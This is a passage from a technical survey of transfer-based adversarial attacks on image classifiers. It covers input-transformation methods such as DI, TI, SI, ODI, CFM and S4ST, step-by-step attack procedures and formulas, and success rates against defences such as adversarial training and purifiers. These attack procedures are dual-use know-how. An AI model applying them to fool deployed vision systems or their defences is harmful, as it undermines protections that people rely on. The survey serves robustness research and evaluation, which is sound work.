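For segmentation, T moves each pixel's label along with the pixel. If the picture changes size, the attacker has to copy the nearest label instead of averaging, because the average of "sky" and "car" is not a class. Padding has no label and should not count in the loss. For detection, T moves the corners of the boxes. In a picture of width W, a box that spans a to b horizontally spans W − b to W − a after a horizontal flip. After a perspective tilt, the attacker can draw the smallest upright box around the moved corners, which is usually somewhat too large.

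BSR is harder to adapt to detection because shuffling can split a car between two distant blocks, which no single box describes. SI and SSA need no correction because they change pixel values without moving anything, and neither does TI, because it computes its gradient on the unshifted picture. Small shifts, like those in DI, leave most pixels inside large objects with the right label even without alignment, and the errors are mainly along the edges.

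## Combined attacks on defended targets

DI, TI and SI change different parts of an attack step, so an attacker can use all three at once. Dong and colleagues combined TI with DI to make TI-DIM, and Lin and colleagues added SI and the Nesterov look-ahead to make SI-NI-TI-DIM. Both combinations fooled most of the defences available at the time. Some input transformations help most against defended targets, but this depends on the defence, and these results can make the pattern look more general than it is.

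### One step of SI-NI-TI-DIM

The attacker starts with the current adversarial image and the accumulated gradient g from earlier steps, and then does the following:

1. Move the image a little way along g (the Nesterov look-ahead).
2. Make five copies of the result, with intensities of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16.
3. Resize and pad each copy with probability p, using a new random draw for each.
4. Compute the surrogate's gradient on every copy, trace it back to the original pixels, and average the five.
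5. Smooth the average with TI's kernel W.
6. Divide the smoothed gradient by the sum of its absolute values.
7. Add it to the momentum.
8. Change every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign, and clip to the budget.

In symbols, with T_i for the random resizing and padding of copy i and m = 5:

$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t, \qquad \bar g_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J\big(f(T_i(x/2^i)), y\big)\Big|_{x=x^{nes}_t}$$

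$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{W * \bar g_t}{\|W * \bar g_t\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}^{\epsilon}_{x}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The look-ahead has to come first so that the gradient is measured where the momentum is about to take the image. The attacker then discards the look-ahead image and applies the update to x^adv. With this normalisation, the look-ahead is so small that the attack is practically SI-TI-DIM with ordinary momentum.

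Steps 2 and 3 could swap places, because halving an image's pixel values and then padding it with zeros gives the same result as padding it first. It matters more that every copy gets its own random draw. With p = 0.5, plain DI leaves the image untransformed in half of its steps, while all five copies are left unresized in only one step out of 32. The combination therefore samples more sizes and positions than DI does, but it requires five gradient evaluations per step.

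The gradients can be averaged only after the backward pass has mapped each one back to the original pixels, because the resized copies don't line up with one another. Smoothing comes after averaging only to save computation. Convolution is linear, so smoothing all five gradients before averaging them would give the same result.

The order of smoothing and normalisation changes the result. For example, suppose two steps produce the gradients (4, −4, 4, −4) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the kernel is (¼, ½, ¼). If the attacker normalises first, the absolute values of each gradient sum to 1. Smoothing then reduces this sum to 0.125 for the first gradient and 0.875 for the second, so the second step has seven times the weight of the first in the momentum. Smoothing before normalising gives both steps the same weight, as normalisation is meant to do.

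The attacker takes the sign last because this step discards all information about size. If the attacker smoothed after taking the sign, many pixels would move by less than α, leaving part of the budget unused.

### Results with four surrogates

Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on four normally trained networks together (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152), averaging the networks' class scores with equal weights. Every attack in the table includes momentum.

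| Target | MI-FGSM | DI | TI | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 50.5% | 66.0% | 76.4% | 84.8% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 48.3% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 82.7% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 32.8% | 45.9% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| HGD | 38.6% | 57.7% | 73.3% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 51.7% | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| JPEG compression | 67.7% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 83.4% |
| TVM | 50.1% | 64.1% | 72.1% | 79.8% |
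| Third-placed entry | 43.9% | 63.7% | 71.4% | 83.1% |
| *Average* | 45.6% | 61.9% | 72.8% | 82.0% |

Lin and colleagues also used four normally trained surrogates, with ResNet-101 in place of ResNet-152. SI-NI-TI-DIM fooled the three ensemble adversarially trained models 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% for TI-DIM. Few of these successes are errors the models would make anyway, since I-FGSM examples made on Inception-v3 fooled them only 3% to 6% of the time.

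They also tested six other defences: HGD, random resizing and padding, the third-placed competition entry, randomised smoothing, and two that compress the image (JPEG-based feature distillation and ComDefend, which uses a neural network). Their attack had an average success rate of 90.3%, against 75.6% for TI-DIM and 38.9% for MI-FGSM. Randomised smoothing was the hardest to fool, with a success rate of 71.4%, compared with between 91% and 97% for the other five.

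This doesn't contradict the guarantee of randomised smoothing, which covers only perturbations of small Euclidean length. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 16 levels produces a perturbation of length about 24 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, far more than such guarantees usually cover.

### The gains are uneven

Lin and colleagues also tested the combination with one component removed at a time, so we can estimate what each adds to the other two. The table shows averages over three normally trained targets (Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101) and the three ensemble adversarially trained ones.

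| Attack | Normal targets, from Inception-v3 | Defended targets, from Inception-v3 | Defended targets, from four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-NI-TI-DIM | 80.7% | 53.0% | 93.5% |
| Without DI | 73.2% | 43.7% | 89.3% |
| Without TI | 80.6% | 30.6% | 81.0% |
| Without SI and the look-ahead | 61.7% | 32.0% | 79.6% |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TI adds 22 points on defended targets and nothing on normal ones. SI and the look-ahead add about 20 points on both but account for four fifths of the computation. DI adds 7 to 9 points on both.

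TI shows the same pattern when combined with DI alone. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to DI lowers the success rate on Inception-v4 from 67.7% to 66.1% and raises it on Inc-v3ens3 from 20.5% to 38.6%. Averaged over all four single surrogates, TI adds about 1 percentage point on normal targets and 16 on defended ones. Lin and colleagues used a 7×7 kernel throughout, so the difference isn't due to using a different kernel for each kind of target.

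The number of surrogates matters even more than TI. Using all four instead of Inception-v3 alone adds 40 points on the defended targets. The choice of a single surrogate also matters. Inception-v3 is the worst of the four for attacking Inc-v3ens3, even though the two have the same architecture. It reaches 61.5%, compared with 72.6% for ResNet-101.

### Why defended targets might gain more

Adding TI to DI in the four-surrogate test raises success against JPEG compression by only 0.9 points, from 82.5% to 83.4%. The gain is 32 points on IncRes-v2ens, which doesn't clean its input. This difference is hard to explain by smooth perturbations surviving input cleaning, because JPEG compression leaves coarse patterns mostly intact and should show that effect most clearly.

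A ceiling effect only partly explains TI's small gain against JPEG. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, DI succeeds 30.7% of the time against JPEG and 24.2% against Inc-v3ens3, so both leave plenty of room for improvement. Adding TI raises the success rate by 6 points against JPEG and 23 points against Inc-v3ens3. When Dong and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, adding TI lowered the four-surrogate result against JPEG from 60.3% to 58.4%.

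DI, however, helps more against JPEG than against any of the other seven defences when Inception-v3 is the surrogate. Normally trained targets show the same pattern of a large gain from DI and a small one from TI, so compression probably does little to change what the classifier behind it is sensitive to. Defensive training does seem to change this, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that defended models remain vulnerable mainly at low frequencies.

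Another possibility is that some defences use the attack's own transformation. The obvious candidate is the defence that resizes and pads the image at random. DI gained 24 points against it in the competition setting, where the attacker had the gradients of the classifier behind the random layers. In the transfer setting, we can compare the defence with its bare classifier, IncRes-v2ens. MI-FGSM from four surrogates fools both 32.8% of the time, so the random layers add no protection that DI could undo. Adding DI gains 13 points on the bare classifier and 19 on the protected one, so the shared transformation may account for the extra 6 points or so. But DI gains just as much on HGD, which doesn't resize anything.

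Low starting rates are a more serious alternative explanation, because a target at 20% can gain 80 points, while one at 80% can gain only 20. They seem to explain most of the differences among the eight defences in the four-surrogate test. TI tends to add more where DI's success rate is lower, and the success rates on all eight end up between 78% and 85%.

A lack of room for improvement can't explain why TI's effect differs between defended and normal targets. TI-DIM from Inception-v3 has a 66.1% success rate on Inception-v4, a normal target, and adding SI with the look-ahead raises it to 85.5%. The success rate could therefore have been higher, but TI didn't raise it.

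### How much of the success rate is attack

The defended targets in the 2019 papers were mostly ensemble adversarially trained models and the entries to one competition. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues adds harder ones, such as the adversarially trained model on which even I-FGSM scores 39.7%. That score is probably due to the model getting many clean images wrong. For this model, they cite a fast form of adversarial training that uses one-step perturbations from a random starting point instead of full PGD.

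The benchmark doesn't report the model's error on clean images, but a clean error of about 39% would explain its results. MI-FGSM, DI, TI, SI and Admix differ widely on undefended models, but on this model they all score between 40.6% and 41.8%. The lowest score of any untargeted attack is 38.4%, for ADA, which uses a trained generator.

Direct measurements on similar models support the estimate. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images and also reported each defence's accuracy on the clean images. The table converts those accuracies to error rates. The surrogate is ResNet-50.

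| Defence | Clean images | PGD | DI | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean limit | 56.8% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| HGD | 2.0% | 84.5% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 78.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

On the first model, DI and TI raise the error rate by 0.7 percentage points, or about 35 of 5,000 images, while PGD does not raise it at all. A reader who saw only the success rates would think the attacks work more than a fifth of the time.

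If an attack leaves the model's existing errors in place, the share of correctly classified images that it manages to change is

$$a = \frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

where s is the reported success rate and e the error on clean images. With e at 39%, MI-FGSM's 40.6% in the 2026 benchmark becomes about 3%, TI's 41.7% becomes 4%, and the 60.9% of OPS, the strongest input transformation there, becomes 36%.

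The assumption behind the formula doesn't always hold. Zhao and colleagues report that the purifier NRP has an error rate of 9.8% on clean images but only 2.0% on images from GAP, a generator-based attack. Purification may damage some clean images more than perturbed ones. The formula is probably accurate enough for adversarially trained models, where weak attacks hardly change the error rate.

### Five defences in the 2026 benchmark

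Wang and colleagues tested each transformation separately with momentum, so their results don't include SI-NI-TI-DIM. The surrogate is again ResNet-50. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the average over the seven undefended models other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
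| DI | 50.9% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| TI | 31.1% | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| SI | 48.5% | 40.8% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 60.3% | 17.7% |
| Admix | 61.1% | 41.8% | 50.7% | 30.1% | 65.1% | 20.7% |
| SSA | 75.6% | 46.0% | 72.9% | 36.5% | 75.3% | 35.0% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 44.8% | 84.7% | 33.2% | 76.3% | 32.4% |
| STM | 79.3% | 49.0% | 82.7% | 41.8% | 79.3% | 43.6% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

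DI, SI, Admix, SSA, BSR and STM gain more over MI-FGSM on HGD than on undefended models, but less on the other four defences. DI gains 24 points on HGD, 17 on undefended models and at most 7 on the other defences. OPS also gains more on DiffPure than on undefended models, but its gain on undefended models is limited because it fools them almost every time.

As claimed, TI raises the success rate against DiffPure (by 19 points), HGD (7.5) and randomised smoothing (5). But it lowers the rate by 2 points against NRP, and its 1-point gain on the adversarially trained model is too small to matter. On undefended models, TI lowers the rate by 3 points.

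TI looks most useful when compared with BSR. BSR fools undefended models almost three times as often as TI, using 20 gradient evaluations per step instead of one, but the two perform about equally well against randomised smoothing (32.5% and 33.2%) and DiffPure (32.3% and 32.4%). Both defences add random noise to the image, which may disrupt a fine-grained perturbation more easily than a smooth one. If so, the idea that smooth perturbations survive cleaning would still be partly right.

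Zhao and colleagues found that the purifier NRP removes smooth perturbations well but fine-grained ones badly, which they attribute to its training on relatively smooth perturbations. The results on NRP call for caution, however, because momentum lowers the attack success rate from 78.9% to 49.4% in their tests but raises it from 42.3% to 58.5% in the benchmark.

HGD now looks like a weak defence. Against BSR, SSA and OPS, it does about as badly as the average undefended model. I-FGSM fools it only 5.9% of the time in the benchmark, but PGD, nearly the same attack, succeeds 84.5% of the time in tests by Zhao and colleagues. They built every defence on a ResNet, the same family as their surrogate, to separate the effect of the defence from the effect of an unfamiliar architecture. Most of HGD's apparent protection against plain iterative attacks in the benchmark may therefore come from using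 a classifier whose architecture differs from the surrogate's.

The comparison between DI and TI on HGD also depends on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues found a large lead for TI with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. In their tests with ResNet-152, the two were about equal, at 31.8% and 32.6%, and DI leads by 17 points with the benchmark's ResNet-50.

On DiffPure, TI beats DI by 12 points in the benchmark, but Zhao and colleagues measured 16.1% for both, probably because they tested a different version of TI. They gave every transformation the same number of random copies, which makes sense for TI only if the attack actually shifts the image instead of smoothing the gradient. They also ran DI and TI without momentum, so the two evaluations aren't directly comparable. But if they did use real shifts, shifting had no advantage over DI on DiffPure, and the large gain in the benchmark must come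 from the smoothing.

Against adversarially trained models, using an adversarially trained surrogate is more effective than any of the basic transformations. Of the 23 attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested, 22 left the first model in their table with an error between 21.7% and 26.0%. The other attack, RFA, computes its perturbations on an adversarially trained surrogate and produced an error of 62.0%.

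## Targeted attacks

Nearly all the success rates so far are for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks are harder because the unseen model has to assign one particular wrong class. If the surrogate classifies a perturbed image of a dog as a wolf and the unseen model classifies it as a fox, an untargeted attack has worked on both models, but an attack aimed at "wolf" has worked only on the surrogate.

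Input transformations make a bigger difference in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, untargeted MI-FGSM without input transformations has an average success rate of 34.3% on the undefended models in the 2026 benchmark. In *S4ST*, a targeted version with momentum and TI's smoothing averages only 0.8% on 14 unseen models, even after 900 steps.

### How much harder it is

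In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested targeted perturbations on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels per image. They computed the perturbations on four surrogates with different architectures and applied them to 100 images that the service had labelled correctly. The correct label disappeared from the list for 51% of the images, but the target class appeared for only 18%, even when counting any position in the list and labels with a similar meaning.

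The success rate also depends on the target class. Zhao and colleagues' best overall attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the class the model already ranked second for the clean image, and 52.8% of the time when it was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes. Targeting the second-ranked class is close to an untargeted attack, so results for such easy classes are weak evidence of how well targeted attacks work in general. Most studies use the target class assigned to each competition image.

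### Hundreds of steps and a different loss

Earlier studies had mostly stopped after 20 steps or fewer, as untargeted attacks do, and concluded that simple targeted attacks hardly transfer. Zhao and colleagues combined DI, TI (with a 5×5 kernel) and momentum, and ran the attack for 300 steps of size 2 with the usual budget of 16. This took about three seconds per image. They also replaced the cross-entropy with the logit loss, which the attacker minimises:

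$$L_{logit} = -z_t$$

Here z_t is the surrogate's logit for the chosen class t, which is its raw score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Target | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
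| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the two losses perform almost equally after 20 steps but differ by 30 points after 300, so a short test would have missed most of the difference.

According to Zhao and colleagues, targeted attacks that use cross-entropy stop improving because the gradient shrinks. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target class's logit z_t is p_t − 1, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for that class, and p_t soon approaches 1. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1, so it does not shrink.

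This can't be the whole explanation, because the momentum formula divides every gradient by its own size. Writing out the full gradient of the cross-entropy shows what is left after this division:

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j\neq t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_j\Big)$$

The factor in front cancels. Inside the brackets, the first term raises the score of the chosen class, as the logit loss does, and the sum lowers the scores of the surrogate's highest-scoring other classes, which may be different in another model. Zhao and colleagues found that the C&W loss, which also pushes other classes down, did consistently worse than the logit loss, and they suspect that this suppression is the reason. Rounding may add to the problem, because in 32-bit arithmetic p_t becomes exactly 1 once the chosen class leads by about 17, and the term that raises its score then becomes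 zero.

The choice of loss matters less when the surrogates resemble the target. In a test with several surrogates, some from the target's own family, the logit loss had an average success rate of 88.1% after 100 steps, compared with 87.7% for cross-entropy.

The long logit attack also performs comparably to methods that need far more preparation. TTP trains a separate image generator for every target class on additional data. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, TTP reached 79.6% on DenseNet-121, compared with 75.9% for the logit attack. With four ResNets, the logit attack reached 99.4% and TTP 92.9%.

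Long runs have since become standard. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks in their 2026 benchmark, instead of the usual 10.

### With and without DI

Of the three components, DI contributes most to targeted transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while TI alone or momentum alone hardly improved on the plain iterative attack. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives numerical results. All the attacks in its table use momentum, TI, the logit loss and 300 steps. "Resized DI" is the variant by Zou and colleagues that returns the padded image to its normal size. The last column is Byun and colleagues' own method.

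| Surrogate → target | No transformation | DI | Resized DI | Object-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 8.4% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 3.2% | 62.2% | 67.8% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 10.5% | 32.4% | 67.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 6.5% | 43.6% | 55.9% | 71.6% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 1.0% | 11.2% | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 0.1% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 32.1% |
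| *Seconds per image, ResNet-50* | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.0 |

The first row closely reproduces Zhao and colleagues' 72.5% for the full combination. In the same row, a long run with the logit loss but without DI reaches only 8.4%. DI with cross-entropy reached 42.6% in Zhao and colleagues' test, so DI seems to matter more than the loss, though the two work best together.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DI outperforms TI because it draws new random values at every step, while TI's kernel stays fixed. A more basic difference is that TI computes its gradient on the current image, which the surrogate may already assign to the target class with high confidence. DI uses a new version of the image each time, and the attack has to make the surrogate classify that version as the target too.

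Results for ATTA, which trains a network to destroy the perturbation, also suggest that varying the transformation between steps matters. ATTA reached 14.7% on DenseNet-121 in the same setting, and Byun and colleagues think that reusing one fixed transformation for hundreds of steps limits it.

The choice of surrogate still severely limits targeted attacks. Inception-v3, the surrogate used for many of the untargeted results, is a very poor one for this purpose. In Byun and colleagues' tests, DI examples generated on it succeed at most 5.4% of the time against any of the nine target models.

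### Rendering the image on three-dimensional objects

People can recognise a photograph printed on a cushion although the fabric bends it and the light changes its colours. Byun and colleagues reasoned that if a perturbed picture really looks like the chosen class to a model, the model should recognise that class on a cushion too. Their object-based diverse input (ODI) does the following at every step:

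1. Pick a pillow, a book or a snack package at random and paint it in a random plain colour.
2. Place the current adversarial image on its surface.
3. Draw a camera position, with each of three angles up to 35° either way and a distance between 0.8 and 1.2 times the default, and random lighting.
4. Render the scene in front of a background of random pixels and feed the result to the surrogate.

The renderer is differentiable, so the gradient flows back through the scene to the flat image, and the attacker submits only that image. Athalye and colleagues also optimised through a renderer to make their turtle, but their aim was to produce an adversarial object.

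ODI's advantage over DI is largest where DI is weakest, such as from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, where the success rate rises from 10.5% with DI to 67.4% with ODI. ODI still uses one gradient evaluation per step, and the extra time goes into rendering. Against two adversarially trained targets, ODI's success rates from ResNet-50 were only 0.7% and 1.7%, although DI and resized DI were both at 0%. ODI also needs reasonably large images, because a 32-pixel picture would lose too much detail when rendered on an object.

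Byun and colleagues varied the camera's angle and distance, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the pillow as the only object. A wider range of angles helped up to a point, as with BSR's rotations. The success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 8.1% with angles up to 5° to 31.6% with angles up to 35°, then fell to 30.1% at 45°. Fixing the distance lowered the rate from 31.6% to 23.4%.

The choice of object also affects the results. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, a book gave 52.8% and a ball 17.1%. Using the three chosen objects instead of all six candidates improved results by 2 to 5 points on the undefended targets.

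### Mixing features instead of pixels

Clean feature mixup (CFM) moves Admix's idea inside the network. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, first run the clean images through the surrogate in batches and store the outputs of its deeper layers. At each attack step, every such layer has a 10% chance of blending its current output f with a stored one:

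$$f' = (1-\alpha)\odot f + \alpha \odot f^{clean}_{s}$$

The index s refers to an image chosen at random from the batch, which may be the image under attack. The mixing weight α is drawn separately for each channel, between 0 and 0.75. The perturbation has to produce the target class even though the stored features shift the surrogate's prediction back towards the correct class if they come from the same image, or towards another image's class if they come from that image.

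The table shows averages over nine unseen target models, excluding the surrogate. Every attack runs for 300 steps with momentum, TI and the logit loss. Admix runs without its intensity-scaled copies so that the comparison is between mixing pixels and mixing features.

| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized DI | 44.0% | 4.9% | 3.3 |
| Resized DI with Admix | 53.5% | 9.2% | 9.7 |
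| Resized DI with SI | 58.8% | 7.6% | 16.2 |
| ODI | 66.0% | 21.7% | 9.1 |
| Resized DI with CFM | 72.0% | 32.9% | 3.7 |

CFM beats Admix by 18 to 24 points. It also takes well under half the time, because it needs only one extra forward pass for the whole attack and some blending at each step.

An ablation of CFM is also relevant to whether Admix needs images from other classes, since CFM keeps most of its lead over Admix without mixing in other images. With a lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, full CFM averaged 61.9% on ten difficult targets and Admix averaged 37.0%. When each image could mix only with its own clean features, CFM's average fell to 55.7%.

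### Choosing transformations without the target

The three objects in ODI did best on the same target models used for its main results. An attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know which objects work best on it. *S4ST* argues more generally that researchers choose and tune transformations by their success on supposedly unseen models, so the published attacks depend on feedback that the setting forbids.

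S4ST, an attack centred on resizing, instead uses two measurements on the surrogate alone. One of them, self-alignment, measures how well a transformation undoes overfitting. S4ST made targeted adversarial images without any transformation, so that they fitted the surrogate very closely. It then applied a candidate transformation to these images and checked whether the surrogate's features returned to those of the clean images. For each of 1,000 images, it listed the 100 images with the most similar features, first using the transformed adversarial versions and then the clean versions. The score is the average share of images that appear on both lists.

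Without a transformation, the score was 0.10, about the overlap expected between two random lists of 100, so the attack had erased almost all trace of the original similarities. On clean images, the surrogate and other models scored 0.42 against each other. Among the basic transformations, resizing restored the most similarity, and did so over the widest range of strengths.

Self-alignment involves only finished images, not the hundreds of steps that produce them. The second measurement, self-transferability, covers complete attacks. The developers run an attack with some transformation 𝒯 and test the result on the surrogate behind a different, simple transformation B, as if B were a defence:

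$$ST_B = \mathbb{E}\big[f_t(B(x^{adv}_{\mathcal{T}})) - f_t(B(x))\big]$$

Here f_t is the surrogate's probability for the chosen class. If two simple transformations give closely correlated scores across many attacks, using both is probably redundant. Resizing overlapped heavily with rotation and other geometric changes, and much less with changes of colour.

S4ST therefore combines resizing with flips and random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In its basic form, it draws a resizing factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7 in 90% of the steps. If the factor is below 1, S4ST shrinks a 299-pixel image to as little as 176 pixels and pads it; if it is above 1, S4ST crops a square at least 176 pixels wide and enlarges it to 299. The full version resizes six blocks of the image independently. These values came from a search for the highest self-transferability, which took a little over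 two hours and used 50 images and no other model.

Tests on 14 unseen models supported the choice of resizing. With ResNet-50 as the source model, simple resizing alone had an average success rate of 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for shearing and 48.4% for a change of perspective. DI's usual range of sizes is too narrow for this task. Widening it raised DI's success rate from 22.4% to 36.6%, and combining enlargement with shrinking gave 56.8%.

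The next table compares the complete attacks on the same 14 models after 900 steps.

| Transformation | Average success | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| Admix | 2.1% | 6.27 |
| SI | 4.4% | 6.11 |
| SSA | 19.8% | 1.43 |
| DI | 22.4% | 1.44 |
| Resized DI | 27.3% | 1.24 |
| ODI | 58.1% | 5.11 |
| S4ST, resizing only | 58.2% | 1.24 |
| S4ST, full | 83.0% | 1.45 |

The block-wise attack SIA reached 58.3%. The full S4ST's lead is too large to be due to chance, but tuning may explain part of it. Its settings come from a search designed for long targeted attacks, while DI gained 14 points just from a wider range. The claim that S4ST needs no feedback is also limited, because the evidence that self-transferability is a good guide comes from comparing it with success on 14 other models, though this is a much weaker dependence than tuning each setting on the targets.

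The older methods rank in almost the reverse of their untargeted order. Admix and SI beat DI in most of the untargeted tests above, but they barely work in targeted attacks, even though their running times suggest about five gradient evaluations per step. Both keep every object at its original size and position. Adding either one to resized DI still improved it by 9 points or more in the CFM experiments with ResNet-50 as the source model.

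## Comparisons at equal computing cost

The attacks that beat DI in untargeted tests usually compute more gradients at every step. The table gives the usual settings for ten-step attacks.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per step | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| DI, TI | 1 | 10 |
| SI | 5 | 50 |
| L2T | 10 | 100 |
| Admix | 15 | 150 |
| SSA, STM, SIA, BSR | 20 | 200 |
| PAM | 32 | 320 |

The extra gradient evaluations help regardless of the transformation. The gradient on a randomly transformed copy is the sum of a part that all copies share and a part that depends on the particular draw. If the draws are independent, averaging N copies keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the random part by N. With 20 copies, the standard deviation of the random part falls by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Momentum already does some of this averaging across steps, so the benefit in practice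 is smaller.

When BSR with 20 copies beats DI with one copy, the cause could be the shuffled blocks, the averaging of gradients over copies, or both. An attacker with enough compute to run BSR could also run DI with 20 copies per step.

### DI with as many copies as its successors

Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared DI, TI, SI, variance tuning and Admix using the same number of copies for each. They criticize earlier papers for comparing attacks that use several copies with attacks that use one, and for testing a new method A only by comparing A plus B with B. For example, Admix includes SI's scaled copies, so its lead over SI doesn't show how well mixing works without them.

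They therefore reduced every attack to its core, so Admix used only mixing, and variance tuning used only random noise. The surrogate was Inception-v3, and the targets were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. The tests used 5,000 images that all four networks classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 16.

In one test, every attack used five copies per step and ran for up to 100 steps. DI always did best, TI often came second, and Admix transferred very poorly. Another test used 1, 5 or 20 copies. All five attacks improved with more copies, and DI and TI beat the other three at each setting.

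Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves. They give exact rates for their broader evaluation, which uses five copies and 50 steps, but the rates for DI and TI against HGD are too close to 100% to be much evidence about the ranking.

The journal version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the finding and states in its abstract that DI outperforms all similar follow-up attacks. In a preprint of the article, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also report that TI is consistently worse than DI.

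The comparison covers only four methods, the latest from 2021, so "all" is a strong word. It leaves out SSA, SIA, BSR and L2T. At least one newer attack, SID, seems to beat DI on several models with the same number of copies. The Admix result shows that mixing alone is weak, but it doesn't rule out that mixing adds something to scaled copies.

Zhao and colleagues enlarged the image by at most 10% in DI, as in the original attack, so a wide resizing range doesn't explain DI's win. DI might have done even better with a wider range, since wider ranges worked much better in S4ST's targeted tests.

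Their explanation for the ranking is less convincing than the ranking itself. They argue that DI produces the most diverse copies, and measure diversity by the average change in the surrogate's highest class score when the image is transformed. The change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI, 0.00039 for SI, 0.000091 for the noise and −0.035 for Admix.

But an average change can be close to zero even when the copies vary a lot, because increases and decreases cancel. Admix's change is also the second largest in absolute size, although Zhao and colleagues count it as the least diverse. SI's change is surprisingly small, given that its faintest copy has a sixteenth of the original contrast.

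### One copy per step in the 2023 benchmark

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, equalised computation by giving every transformation one copy of the image per step. They used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate and the other nine as targets. The ten are three older convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3), two newer ones (EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four vision transformers, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. The main tests ran for 100 steps of size 1 with a perturbation budget of 8, half the usual 16.

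The benchmark reports the targets' accuracy. All ten networks classified the 5,000 clean images correctly, so subtracting the accuracy from 100% gives the success rate.

Li and colleagues ran a grid search over combinations of transformations and optimisers. They included uniform random noise and a method that drops half of the perturbation's patches at every step, as well as the familiar methods. The table gives success rates averaged over all ten surrogates.

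| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 8.4% |
| SI without momentum | 11.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 12.4% |
| Noise, patch dropping, DI, TI and momentum | 57.6% |
| The same, with SI | 56.7% |
| The same, with Admix (including SI) | 55.9% |

The best combination used momentum with a look-ahead along the previous gradient, but switching to ordinary or Nesterov momentum changed the average by less than 0.1 points. At the usual budget of 16, the best combination reached 77.3%, compared with 16.3% for I-FGSM. Combining transformations that take little computation can therefore produce a strong attack with only one gradient evaluation per step, although 100 steps take as much computation in total as ten steps of L2T.

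The detailed results appear to list the ten weakest and ten strongest combinations. SI alone is among the weakest, but DI alone and TI alone are not, so each probably outperforms SI. All ten strongest combinations contain both DI and TI. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' ranking.

However, reducing SI to one copy may have weakened it. Li and colleagues picked one of its five scaled copies at random at each step. In the standard attack, the chain-rule factor gives the faintest copy little weight. Single-copy SI is a somewhat different attack, because normalising the gradient or taking its sign removes this factor, so the faintest copy counts as much as any other.

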